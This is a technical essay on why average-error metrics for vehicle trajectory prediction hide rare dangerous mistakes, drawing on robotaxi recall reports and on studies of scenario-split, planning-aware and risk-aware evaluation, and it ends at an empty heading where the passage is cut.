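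Some newer recordings come with a measured error. For *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), researchers filmed a 2.2 km road from the air and marked 40 control points along it by hand. They compared the distances in the extracted paths with these points and calculated the errors in position, speed and spacing. They could then use the aerial paths to check Waymo's data. Readers can use an error estimate like this to see whether one predictor's improvement over another is larger than the uncertainty in the positions.

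NGSIM can still be useful as a second test. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* is trained on highD and tested on NGSIM without retraining, so it cannot have learned the quirks of the I-80 cameras. The researchers also test it on a reconstructed version of the first I-80 period to see how much smoothing the recorded paths affects the result.

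## How an average hides rare and dangerous situations

Suppose a predictor is off by 1 m in 999 test cases and by 10 m in one. Its mean error is 1.009 m and its RMSE is √1.099 ≈ 1.048 m. If every error were 1 m, both scores would be 1 m, so the large mistake adds 9 mm to the mean and about 5 cm to the RMSE. Differences of that size are easy to overlook in a results table. Both scores would be the same whether the 10 m error involved a car about to cross the ego vehicle's path or one driving away behind it.

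More generally, if a share p of the cases has a large error L and the rest have an error e, then

mean = e + p(L − e)

RMSE² = e² + p(L² − e²)

Suppose a model's error is 1 m in ordinary cases and 10 m in bad ones. Bad cases raise the mean error by 10% when they make up one case in 90, and raise RMSE by 10% when they make up about one in 470. RMSE is more sensitive because it squares the errors, but it still can't reveal events that happen once in 100,000 cases.

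Squaring helps more when choosing between two models. Suppose a second model is 1 cm more accurate in each of the 999 routine cases. It can then be almost 10 m worse in the remaining case, with an error of about 20 m instead of 10 m, and still match the first model's mean error. To match the first model's RMSE, it can be only about 1 m worse in that case. Under either score, small gains across many routine cases can still offset a much larger error in a rare one.

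### Crashes that followed a wrong prediction

A crash in San Francisco on 3 June 2022 is an example of such a rare event. A robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, was turning left across oncoming traffic. A car was approaching at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, so the robotaxi braked hard in the middle of its turn. The car went straight on and hit the robotaxi's rear right side. The crash injured two people, as Shepardson reported in *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (2022).

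In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. Suppose each turn supplied one test case, with an error of 20 m in the crash and 1 m in every other turn. The crash would add 0.15 mm to the mean error and 1.6 mm to the RMSE. A test set of 24,000 turns would have about an 18% chance of containing such a case. The rate is also very uncertain, because a single event is compatible with anything from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million.

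Whether the prediction was a mistake is debatable. The police put most of the blame on the speeding driver, and Cruise argued that it was reasonable to expect a car in a right-turn lane to turn right. According to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise filed the recall of 80 vehicles because NHTSA suggested it. But Cruise concluded that its updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

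A clearer case occurred on 23 March 2023, when another Cruise vehicle ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. The software had detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. The software predicted that the rear would follow the hidden front section, which it treated as still moving forward. When the bus slowed down, the robotaxi braked too late. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) traces the fault to a software update released ten weeks earlier, so the older software did not have it.

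The bus collision happened at about 10 mph (16 km/h), according to *Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis in response to crash with bus* (Wessling, 2023). Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that its cars had driven over a million miles without a driver and had no other collision from this problem.

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out from the centre turn lane into the lane beside it. The first robotaxi came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later the second robotaxi hit the pickup too. Neither robotaxi had passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo explained in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that the mismatch between the two trucks' directions had led its software to predict the pickup's motion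 incorrectly.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, describes this arrangement of vehicles as exceptionally rare. By February 2024, Waymo's fleet had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver. But the second collision suggests that the mistake was not rare among cars that met the pickup. All the cars ran similar software, so one could be expected to fail where another had just failed. An average over all driving weights the error in each situation by how often it occurs, so a very rare situation hardly affects the result even if the predictor always gets it wrong.

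The 2025 Zoox crash also depended on an unusual combination of circumstances. A car edged out of a driveway and then stopped, and the robotaxi was travelling at more than 40 mph. According to NHTSA, Zoox confirmed the speed condition in simulation, then resumed driverless operation in slower areas two days after the crash.

These cases show that wrong predictions can contribute to crashes, at least by the companies' own accounts. They don't show how ADE relates to crashes, because no ADE is public for any of these systems. The predictors may have had excellent averages despite these errors, but outsiders can't check. It is also unclear how much the predictor contributed to each crash. In the bus crash, for example, the perception software was no longer detecting the front section, and the rear section was visibly slowing down. The recalls also don't show that the fleets were unsafe overall.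 Waymo's own research found that its vehicles had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

Several recalls in 2026 had causes other than prediction errors. NHTSA (2026) lists 3,791 Waymo driving systems whose software might slow down and then drive into standing water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 Zoox systems that might not respond to heavy smoke. A recall by Avride, another self-driving company, is more closely related to prediction. It followed a federal investigation that cited 21 incidents, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) describes "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". However, that phrase refers to the ego vehicle's movements, not to a wrong prediction about another vehicle.

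### Splitting the test set by situation

Scoring each kind of situation separately is the obvious way to reveal the rare cases that an average hides. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) did this for three predictors on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Two of them, the constant-velocity baseline and an LSTM network that used only each road user's own past motion, predict a single path. The third, MotionCNN, also used the map and the motion of neighbouring road users, and it predicts six paths. It had come third in Waymo's 2021 prediction challenge.

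Waymo had selected about 7% of the recorded paths for its challenge. The researchers scored the selected paths and the rest separately, then sorted all of them by type of movement. These are the results for vehicles, in metres, as minADE averaged over horizons up to 7.6 s:

| Vehicle paths | Constant velocity | LSTM | MotionCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for the challenge | 3.89 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
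| All others | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Stationary throughout | 0 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Stationary at first, then moving | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| Moving at first, then stopping | 1.44 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| First detected 0.1 s before the prediction | 1.32 | 1.45 | 2.75 |

MotionCNN was the best on the selected paths and the worst on the others, even with six guesses against one. It was trained only on the selected paths, whereas the LSTM was trained on all of them, so the result doesn't mean that complex networks are bad at easy cases. Stationary road users accounted for 53% of all paths but only about 0.1% of the selected ones, so MotionCNN's training data included hardly any parked cars.

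If the 7% share also holds for vehicles alone, the average over all vehicle paths would be about 0.51 m for the LSTM, 0.85 m for MotionCNN and 0.87 m for constant velocity. The LSTM would look clearly best by that average, even though its error on the selected paths was 37% higher than MotionCNN's.

Separate scores can mislead too. Constant velocity narrowly had the lowest error for cars that start moving, but it never predicts that a stationary car will start. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues point out that its error stays low if the car remains still for most of the 8 s. A planner that has to pass the car needs information about whether and when it will pull out, and constant velocity provides none.

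Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond ADE and FDE*, split 9,041 nuScenes test cases by road shape and number of road users. They tested one network, AgentFormer, which predicted 3 s ahead from 2 s of history. With a map, its ADE was 1.82 m on straight roads, 2.26 m on curved roads and 1.86 m overall. The reported averages imply that only about 4% to 7% of the cases were on curves, so the 24% higher error there raised the overall ADE by just 3 cm.

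The error fell as scenes became more crowded, from 2.07 m with a single road user to 1.82 m with nine or more. One plausible reason is that crowded traffic moves more slowly. Liu and colleagues write in the abstract that they will compare nearby and distant road users, but their experiments split the scenes by the number of road users instead. They also show two intersections where some predicted paths lead to collisions, even with a map, but these examples don't show how often such failures happen. They propose that a model should count as validated only if it does well in all their categories, but they set no pass mark.

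### Emergency vehicles and an unfamiliar town

*SIREN-Bench* tests predictors in situations that ordinary recordings rarely contain. It simulates seven encounters with an emergency vehicle, such as an ambulance passing between two queues of traffic or crossing a junction against a red light. Each encounter is one episode of 25 to 45 s. The benchmark scores predictions for every vehicle with enough past and future motion data, including the emergency vehicle.

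The constant-velocity model had an RMSE of 5.56 m at 5 s, averaged over the seven encounters. The three networks trained on NGSIM did much worse, with 8.47 m for convolutional social pooling, 13.10 m for STDAN and 14.75 m for BAT. Four networks trained on the urban Argoverse 2 data had errors between 7.77 m and 9.27 m.

None of the networks had been trained on the simulated town, so their errors may not be due to the ambulance. The NGSIM networks had learned from highway traffic but had to predict turns and stops at junctions. *SIREN-Bench* lists several possible causes, including this change of surroundings and the way the researchers adapted each network's inputs, but does not separate their effects.

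The results for each encounter give a clue. The networks' errors below are averages within each group, calculated from the published values.

| Encounter | Constant velocity (m) | Argoverse 2 networks (m) | NGSIM networks (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance passes between two queues | 5.6 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| Cars change lanes to clear its path | 5.3 | 5.7 | 14.8 |
| Red light, traffic in the same direction | 4.6 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
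| Red light, crossing traffic | 3.6 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| Stop sign, traffic in the same direction | 6.5 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Stop sign, crossing traffic | 8.6 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Right turn using the shoulder | 4.8 | 7.7 | 8.2 |

The Argoverse 2 networks nearly matched constant velocity in the first two encounters, where drivers make way for the ambulance, but had more than twice the error of constant velocity at the red lights. In the red-light simulations, the siren is off and the other drivers follow normal traffic rules, so the ambulance can't explain most of the gap. The unfamiliar town seems a likelier cause. The platform has a setting for replaying the same traffic without an emergency, which would test this directly, but the first version of the benchmark doesn't include it.

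*SIREN-Bench* also shows how the choice of average can hide the hardest situation, a stop sign with crossing traffic, which supplies only 340 of the 7,062 test cases (about 5%). In that situation, DeMo alone has an ADE of 3.57 m, against 2.50 m for DeMo with an add-on called RealMotion. Yet when every test case counts equally, DeMo alone has the slightly lower ADE, 1.67 m against 1.68 m. When each encounter counts equally instead, the version with RealMotion has the lower ADE, 1.88 m against 2.01 m.

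### Dangerous cases with small errors

In their study of lane changes around crashed vehicles, Chen and colleagues trained each network on the same type of situation it was tested on. They filmed a busy merging section in Nanjing on weekday mornings for a year, which yielded over 200 hours of usable video and 50 crashes. They measured the danger of each lane change by its time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to touch if both kept their speed and direction. This time fell below 2 s during 41% of the lane changes around a crash, compared with 16% of ordinary mandatory ones and 9% of voluntary ones.

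The six networks in the main comparison still had small errors, with ADEs of 0.71 to 1.01 m over 5 s. Drivers started these lane changes at only 1.3 m/s on average, so even a poor prediction could not miss by much. On NGSIM, by contrast, the constant-velocity baseline had an ADE of about 2.1 m. Adding these lane changes to an ordinary highway test set could therefore lower the average error, even though they are more dangerous than the cases already in it.

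*SIREN-Bench* also tested two of the networks, convolutional social pooling and STDAN, without retraining them. Their ADEs were 3.05 m and 4.59 m, compared with 0.80 m and 0.91 m in Nanjing. Much of that difference must come from the different speeds and roads, but the Nanjing results show that these networks can predict fairly accurately in an unusual situation if they are trained on examples of it.

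Chen and colleagues also counted false crashes, where a predicted path runs into the recorded path of another vehicle. None of the real drivers in the test set crashed. At 5 s, the false-crash rate was 1.9% for their own network, 3.1% for convolutional social pooling and 5.1% for a version of their network that doesn't model whether the driver behind will yield. The simpler version's ADE was only about 5% higher than that of convolutional social pooling, but its false-crash rate was 65% higher.

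The comparison isn't quite even, though. Chen and colleagues ran both versions of their network 20 times per case and counted a false crash if any of the 20 paths collided, while convolutional social pooling had one path per case. If the runs were independent, a rate of 5.1% over 20 runs would mean about 0.26% per run. The runs probably produce similar errors, so the true rate per run is likely higher, but it could still be below 3.1%.

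### Percentiles, worst cases and their limits

Another remedy is to report the largest errors as well as the average. In the example with 999 errors of 1 m and one of 10 m, the mean of the worst 1% is 1.9 m, almost double its value without the 10 m error. The choice of cut-off matters, however. The 99th percentile, the value that 99% of the errors do not exceed, is still 1 m. For the Cruise left turn, the worst 1% would contain about 1,236 cases, and the crash would raise their mean by only 1.5 cm.

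The largest single error is not diluted by averaging, but it depends on one case. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues reported it for the selected vehicle paths. At 7.6 s, MotionCNN had a lower mean final error than the LSTM (10.1 m against 15.8 m) but a larger worst error (150 m against 120 m), so a developer worried about extreme failures might prefer the LSTM.

Some of these extreme values probably come from errors in the recordings. Just 1.1 s ahead, the worst final errors of all three predictors were between 65 m and 73 m. To be that far off, a predictor would have to misjudge a vehicle's speed by more than 200 km/h. Three such different predictors are unlikely to have all made this mistake, and a jump in the recorded positions would explain it better. Checking the worst cases by hand would help to separate bad predictions from bad data. A high percentile is less sensitive than the maximum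 to a few faulty tracks, but it can also miss a few real failures.

Ranking cases by the size of their error would not reliably find the lane changes in Nanjing, because their errors are small. Finding them requires a measure of danger, such as time to collision, or a predefined category.

Comparisons are uncertain when a category contains few cases. If Chen and colleagues calculated their false-crash rates per lane change, the rates of 1.9% and 3.1% correspond to about 8 and 13 false crashes among the roughly 412 lane changes in the test set. Chance could easily explain a difference of five. The lane changes are also not fully independent, because all 1,374 in the dataset come from at most 50 crashes.

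Finding no serious mistakes in a small category is also weak evidence that they are rare. If a predictor makes none in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the 340 cases at the hardest stop sign in *SIREN-Bench*, that limit is about one serious mistake in 113. Those cases overlap heavily and come from one episode, so the actual limit would be even higher.

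Scoring categories separately also requires someone to think of the right ones. The articulated bus would fall under "stopping" in Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues' scheme, where its error would again be averaged with those of ordinary stops. Finer categories soon have too few cases in each. Ten yes-or-no properties make 1,024 combinations, which would leave about nine of Liu and colleagues' 9,041 cases per combination. A definition can also leave a category empty. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues counted road users as still only if their speed never exceeded 0.01 m/s, and found no pedestrians who stood still and then started moving, so their results contain no score for a person who waits at the kerb and then steps into the road.

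After a failure, developers can add a test category for that situation and fill it with simulated variations. But before the Phoenix collisions, they could have tested for pickups towed backwards at an angle only if someone had thought of it.

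## Why equal errors can have unequal consequences

Displacement error is a distance, so it has a size but no direction. If a car is moving into the ego vehicle's lane, predicting it 2 m too far left gives the same error as predicting it 2 m too far right, although only one of these mistakes may make that lane look empty. This problem can affect any ordinary lane change.

### The argument and its limits

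The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. RMSE, ADE and FDE depend only on the sizes of the displacement errors. They ignore the direction of an error, whether it comes at a critical moment for the ego vehicle, and which surrounding vehicle it concerns.
2. The danger that an error creates for the ego vehicle depends on all three.
3. Two sets of predictions can therefore have equal scores and create unequal danger.

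RMSE and average displacement error depend only on the distances between predicted and recorded positions. A predicted position that is 2 m off has the same error whether it is off toward the ego vehicle or away from it. Reporting RMSE separately at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 s shows when errors occur, but the critical moment differs from case to case. If the ego vehicle and a crossing car will both reach the middle of a junction in 3 s, a 5 m error at 3 s could lead the planner to treat the junction as clear. The same error at 5 s, when both vehicles have left, would probably make no difference.

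*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, by McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), illustrates why it matters which road user a prediction error concerns, using the example of two pedestrians, one walking ahead of the ego vehicle and one behind it. The usual scores weight errors for both equally, although the ego vehicle is much more likely to cross paths with the pedestrian ahead.

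This argument shows that predictors with equal scores can pose different risks, but not how often they do. If roughly the same share of every predictor's errors were dangerous, the predictor with the smallest errors would usually still be the safest. Very small errors are nearly harmless in any direction, since a 10 cm error rarely changes which lane a car is predicted to be in. The argument matters most when two predictors have similar average errors and both are often wrong by a metre or more, as the predictors tested on NGSIM are when predicting 5 s ahead.

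### A missed cut-in and an imagined one

A car 1.8 m wide is moving from the right lane into the ego vehicle's lane, which is 3.6 m wide. In the recording, the car's centre is 0.9 m past the lane line after 3 s, so the whole car is just inside the ego lane. Here are four wrong predictions for that moment:

| Predicted position | Displacement error | Where the planner expects the car |
|---|---|---|
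| 1.8 m too far forward | 1.8 m | In the ego lane, with a longer gap |
| 1.8 m too far back | 1.8 m | In the ego lane, with a shorter gap |
| 1.8 m too far left | 1.8 m | In the ego lane, at its far side |
| 1.8 m too far right | 1.8 m | Entirely in the right lane |

All four errors count equally in RMSE, ADE and FDE, and all fall within a 2 m circle like the one Argoverse 2 uses for its miss rate. Only the last would lead the planner to treat the ego lane as free.

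Waymo's miss rate partly addresses this problem, because its window is twice as long in the vehicle's direction of travel as across it. According to the formulas in *ModeSeq* (2024), the window for a fast vehicle extends 2 m along and 1 m across at a horizon of 3 s. The two errors along the lane would therefore count as hits and the two sideways errors as misses. But the window extends equally far to the left and right, so the harmless error to the left also counts as a miss. Its size also doesn't depend on how close the ego vehicle is. If the car cut in only 3 m ahead, an error of 1.8 m along the lane could be dangerous too.

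RMSE, ADE and FDE also stay the same if the predicted and recorded paths are swapped, because the distances between them don't change. A model that predicts a car will stay in its lane when it actually cuts in therefore gets the same scores as one that predicts the cut-in when the car stays in its lane.

For example, an ego vehicle is travelling at 33 m/s, and a car 44 m ahead in the right lane is travelling at 22 m/s. The gap shrinks by 11 m every second, so it will be 11 m when the car enters the ego vehicle's lane 3 s later. Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, so at that moment it will be 11 m divided by 11 m/s, or 1 s.

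If the planner starts responding to the cut-in only then, the ego vehicle must immediately brake hard, at 11² / (2 × 11) = 5.5 m/s² or more, to avoid a collision. With a correct prediction 3 s earlier, it would have had the full 44 m to slow down, and 11² / (2 × 44) ≈ 1.4 m/s² would have been enough. A falsely predicted cut-in would make it brake unnecessarily at the gentler rate until newer predictions corrected the mistake.

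Predicting a manoeuvre that never happens can still cause a crash. In 2022, a Cruise vehicle crashed after braking hard for a turn that the oncoming car never made. A score that always penalised missed manoeuvres more than falsely predicted ones would also be wrong in some situations.

### Weighting errors by their effect on planning

One remedy is to keep ADE and FDE but give more weight to errors that affect the ego vehicle's plan. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) proposed doing this in three steps.

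The first step is to learn a cost function from recorded driving. The cost is a weighted sum of things a driver tries to avoid, such as leaving the centre of the lane, steering or braking hard, and getting close to other vehicles. A method called inverse optimal control searches for weights under which the recorded driving has nearly the lowest possible cost.

The second step is to calculate the gradient of the cost with respect to each predicted position, which measures how much the cost would change if that position moved slightly. The size of the gradient is the planning sensitivity, g. It should be close to zero for a car that the ego vehicle can ignore.

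The third step multiplies each vehicle's error by a weight that depends on its sensitivity. For ADE, the planning-informed score is

piADE = (1/A) × Σₐ f(gₐ) × ADEₐ

where A is the number of surrounding vehicles, ADEₐ is the average error for vehicle a, and f turns its sensitivity into a weight. The same formula works for FDE. One suggested weight is 1 plus the vehicle's share of all the sensitivities in the scene, which lies between 1 and 2.

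They demonstrate the method in a simulation in which another vehicle approaches the ego vehicle head-on. One prediction veers into the ego vehicle's path and the other steers away from it. Both have an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15, but their sensitivities are 0.90 and 0.21. The path that the other vehicle really takes has a sensitivity of 0.57, and the weight in this example is 1 + max(0, g − 0.57):

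| Prediction | Sensitivity | Weight | Weighted ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veers into the ego vehicle's path | 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.100 |
| Steers away | 0.21 | 1 | 0.075 |

The weighted scores are therefore 25% apart, measured from the higher one. (Ivanovic and Pavone describe the higher score as 25% above the lower, but their formula makes it 33%.)

The method weights the two predictions differently, but it gives the extra weight to the one that predicts a false danger. The prediction that steers away understates a possible head-on collision, yet its weight stays at 1. Under the same formula, a falsely predicted cut-in would usually get extra weight and a missed one would not. Using the absolute difference between the two sensitivities would fix this, giving weights of 1.33 for the false danger and 1.36 for the understated one.

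The cost function in this example came from 64 runs of a collision-avoidance program. In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, a longer paper published later the same year, Ivanovic and Pavone instead learned a cost function from human driving in nuScenes. They used it to test Trajectron++, then one of the best predictors. They sorted the surrounding vehicles by planning sensitivity and compared the errors in each group.

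Trajectron++'s most probable paths were most accurate for the vehicles that affected planning most, and least accurate for those with a moderate effect. At least for this predictor, this is evidence against the worst case, in which a low average error comes with large errors for the vehicles that matter most.

The result covers only one predictor, looking 3 s ahead, and a low average error among the important vehicles could still include a few dangerous mistakes. The sorting may also have made the predictor look more accurate on important vehicles than it was. If the sensitivities were calculated from the predicted paths, as in the head-on example, a car that cut in when the predictor didn't expect it to would be classed as unimportant.

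### Comparing the ego vehicle's plans

Another approach runs a planner twice, once with the correct information and once with the imperfect information, and measures how much the plan changes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, did this for software that detects objects, the stage before prediction. Their planner is a neural network that divides the area around the ego vehicle into 30 cm squares and estimates the probability that the vehicle will be in each one at successive moments. The score, Planning KL Divergence (PKL), is

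PKL = Σₜ Σₛ P(s, t) × ln[P(s, t) / Q(s, t)]

where P is the probability of square s at time t when the planner receives the true objects, and Q is the probability when it receives the detected ones. To simplify, imagine a planner with only two options at one moment. With the true objects, it gives 90% to driving on and 10% to stopping. A falsely detected object straight ahead changes this to 20% and 80%, and the score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15. A false object behind the vehicle that leaves the plan unchanged scores zero.

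Philion and colleagues compared PKL with human judgement using 75 scenes in which PKL and the usual nuScenes detection score ranked the danger of errors differently. People agreed with PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. Some comments suggested that respondents had misunderstood the task, for example by assuming the car had crashed.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) provides another example from real recordings. One detector had a mean average precision of 0.49 when the ego vehicle was stationary and 0.51 when it was barely moving, but its PKL was 0.13 when stationary and 1.35 when barely moving. Errors of similar size can therefore have very different effects on a plan, although some of the gap may come from the planner, which does not receive the intended route and so has no information about whether to turn at a junction.

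The same comparison would work for predictions, with recorded and predicted paths in place of true and detected objects. But the size of the change in the plan is only a rough guide to the harm. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) give the example of a falsely detected traffic cone that causes a large but safe detour. In another case, the plan changes less, but the outcome is worse because the vehicle swerves only slightly and hits a cone.

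One proposal is to measure how an error affects the value of each available action. In the example given, a vehicle 2 m wide drives down the middle of a 6 m road, with a cone 2 to 3 m left of the centre. The vehicle loses 10 points for hitting the cone and 5 for an emergency stop. It could safely drive on, but the software places the cone 0 to 1 m left of the centre, an error of 2 m, so the vehicle stops and loses 5 points. If the software had placed the cone 2 to 3 m right of the centre, the error would have been 5 m, but the vehicle would have driven on without losing points.

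McAllister and colleagues applied the idea to training predictors. Their method replaces one person's recorded path with a predicted one, keeping everyone else's recorded path. If the ego vehicle's controller would then act differently, that person gets more weight in training. The method draws several predicted paths and uses the largest change in the controller's action. It counts both missed and falsely predicted dangers, because either can change what the controller does.

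They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the ego vehicle drove along a 200 m road and pedestrians sometimes crossed. These are the results for four ways of training the same network, with 100 runs each:

| Training | ADE (m) | Collisions | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians weighted equally | 2.09 | 11 | 9.97 |
| Weighted by the gradient at the predicted path | 1.98 | 4 | 9.53 |
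| Weighted by the largest change in control | 2.14 | 1 | 9.46 |
| Trained only to give the right controls | 3.48 | 14 | 10.45 |

Weighting by the largest change in control gave a slightly higher ADE than equal weighting but far fewer collisions. Chance would rarely produce a difference as large as 11 to 1, though it could easily explain the difference between 4 and 1. Part of the improvement may come from slower driving. The gradient method, by contrast, had a lower ADE as well as fewer collisions than equal weighting. Training only to give the right controls had the highest ADE and the most collisions. These results suggest that a prediction error's effect on the plan is useful for weighting that error, but may be a poor replacement for accuracy.

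### Measuring collisions and risk

Safety measures for predicted paths are still uncommon. In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues identified only one, the rate at which predicted paths overlap. This measure can give a predictor a better score for missing a real collision.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed measures for cases where a crash is a real possibility in *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios*. They recruited 12 volunteers for a driving simulator, one of whom withdrew because of motion sickness. They programmed nearby vehicles to cut in, merge or brake suddenly. The final dataset has 1,879 dangerous events, 717 of which ended in a collision.

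Their collision miss rate is the share of these collisions in which no predicted path hits another vehicle. They also measured errors in the predicted time of the collision and in the relative speed of the vehicles. The table compares four predictors. The minADE values are for the collisions that happened longest after the prediction, and the miss rates are for all collisions in the test data.

| Predictor | minADE (m) | Collisions missed, most probable path | Collisions missed, all paths |
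|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity (one path) | 4.89 | 32% | 32% |
| GRU, a simple neural network | 3.92 | 59% | 36% |
| HPNet | 2.49 | 21% | 9.2% |
| MTR | 1.94 | 24% | 10.3% |

The results broadly support the usual scores, since the two advanced networks were much better on both displacement error and missed collisions. But the GRU network, despite its lower minADE, missed more collisions with six predicted paths than the constant-velocity model did with one.

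MTR and HPNet also swap ranks. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that choosing a predictor by the usual scores alone is risky. They write that MTR was better on most of those scores, but in their results each network was better on eight of the sixteen. HPNet was better on eight of the eleven collision and risk scores. However, the difference in the last column is small and would amount to fewer than eight collisions even if the test data had included all 717.

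A predictor can also achieve a low collision miss rate by predicting collisions everywhere. Constant velocity may do fairly well on this measure because it never predicts braking or swerving. A version of Wang, Xu and colleagues' own predictor gave an average collision probability of 79% in cases that ended in a collision, but also 28% in cases that did not. To address this, *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning*, a 2025 paper on warning drivers, reports missed collisions and false alarms separately, along with how early the warnings come.

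Equal errors can also affect TTC differently. In the earlier cut-in, placing the car 1.8 m too far forward increases the gap after 3 s from 11 m to 12.8 m and the TTC from 1 s to about 1.2 s, while placing it 1.8 m too far right removes the apparent conflict.

But time-to-collision (TTC) is infinite for two cars travelling side by side at the same speed, no matter how close they are. *SG-CADVLM* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenes, therefore combines TTC with collision probability, distance and post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

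*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the paths that three planners chose for the ego vehicle with an expert driver's path in 151 difficult scenes. Human annotators, assisted by AI models, checked whether each deviation introduced a new threat. The planner with the lowest ADE (2.44 m) added a threat in 65% of scenes, and the one with the highest ADE (2.62 m) did so in 51%. For collision threats alone, the figures were 17% and 9%.

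This study scored the ego vehicle's own path, so it supports the argument about predictions only by analogy. The ADEs also differed by only 7%. For any single planner, larger deviations tended to come with more threats. The relationship was weaker across planners, which is the comparison a benchmark makes when it ranks them by ADE.

Some newer proposals address only part of the problem. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) uses a classifier to decide whether accuracy or a wide range of predicted futures should count more in a given scene, and reports that the resulting score is more closely linked to driving performance than the usual scores are. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) penalizes errors above a set threshold more heavily during training. The penalty depends on the size of the error along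 each axis, so it would be the same for the harmless and dangerous sideways errors in the cut-in example.

### Objections to the alternatives

Planner-based scores depend on the planner. Ivanovic and Pavone object that a bad PKL could come from either the detector or the planner, and that a better planner might tolerate the same errors. They use a cost function instead because different planners can share one. But someone still has to choose the terms in that function, and a different choice could change how the predictors rank.

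The gradient also has limits. McAllister and colleagues point out that many real planners contain rules that have no gradient, and that a gradient measures only the effect of a small change. Ivanovic and Pavone's penalty for getting close to another vehicle is shaped like a bell curve, which is flat at its peak. The gradient of that penalty is therefore zero when a prediction puts another vehicle exactly where the ego vehicle will be, even though the predicted danger is greatest there.

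Weighted scores are also harder to compare. Research groups that use the same cases and formula can compare their ADE in metres directly. If each group weights the errors with its own planner, identical predictions will get different scores, and the scores will change again when a group updates its planner. Philion and colleagues offer a public server that scores every detector with one planner, which makes the results comparable, but they may not apply to a car with a different planner. Publishing the unweighted ADE as well would still let groups compare their errors in metres.

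Cost-function weights learned from ordinary driving may not suit emergencies. Ivanovic and Pavone learned their nuScenes cost function from 128 20-second scenes, about 43 minutes of driving, which probably included few near-collisions. The function gives a weight of 11.9 to being close to another vehicle now and only 0.24 to getting close to one in the predicted future.

Adding the predicted distances also only slightly improved how well the cost function reproduced the human drivers' paths. The average maximum error fell from 63 to 59 cm along one axis and from 70 to 66 cm along the other. Human drivers in calm traffic may seldom need to act on a predicted conflict, so their recordings contain little information about how heavily to weight one.

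## Whether lower prediction error goes with better driving

The most direct way to test whether prediction error matters is to connect different predictors to the same planner, let each combination drive in a simulator, and compare each predictor's error with how well the car drove. The few experiments of this kind have had conflicting results. In one, ADE on recorded data had no clear relationship with driving performance. In another, the car generally drove better with more accurate predictors, but only with one of two planners. The results also depend on computing time and on what the researchers count as good driving.

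### Eight predictors in a simulated city

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared eight predictors. Two assume constant velocity or constant acceleration. Two are nearest-neighbour methods, which find the most similar past paths in the training data and reuse what happened next. The other four are neural networks, two of which also use a map.

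Each predictor worked with two planners. RVO is a simple planner that treats the predicted paths as certain and picks a speed that avoids them. DESPOT searches many possible futures and allows for prediction errors and other road users' reactions. Both controlled only the ego vehicle's speed, while a separate program steered it along a 50 m path.

The tests took place in SUMMIT, a simulator that puts cars, cyclists and pedestrians on streets taken from real maps and makes them react to the ego vehicle. Each experiment tested every predictor in 50 scenarios. The driving score is the average of safety, speed and smoothness, each rescaled to between 0 and 1.

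To measure error in the ordinary open-loop way, Tran and colleagues recorded almost 60,000 scenarios in the same simulator and used 80% of them to train the predictors. The recorded and simulated road users therefore followed the same rules, so a mismatch between them can't explain the results.

Across the eight predictors, ADE on the recordings had no significant correlation with the driving score for either planner. With DESPOT, the car tended to drive better with the less accurate predictors, although chance could explain that. The researchers then calculated ADE for the predictions each system made while driving. They call this dynamic ADE and the ordinary version static ADE. Lower dynamic ADE went with better driving for both planners.

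### The dynamics gap

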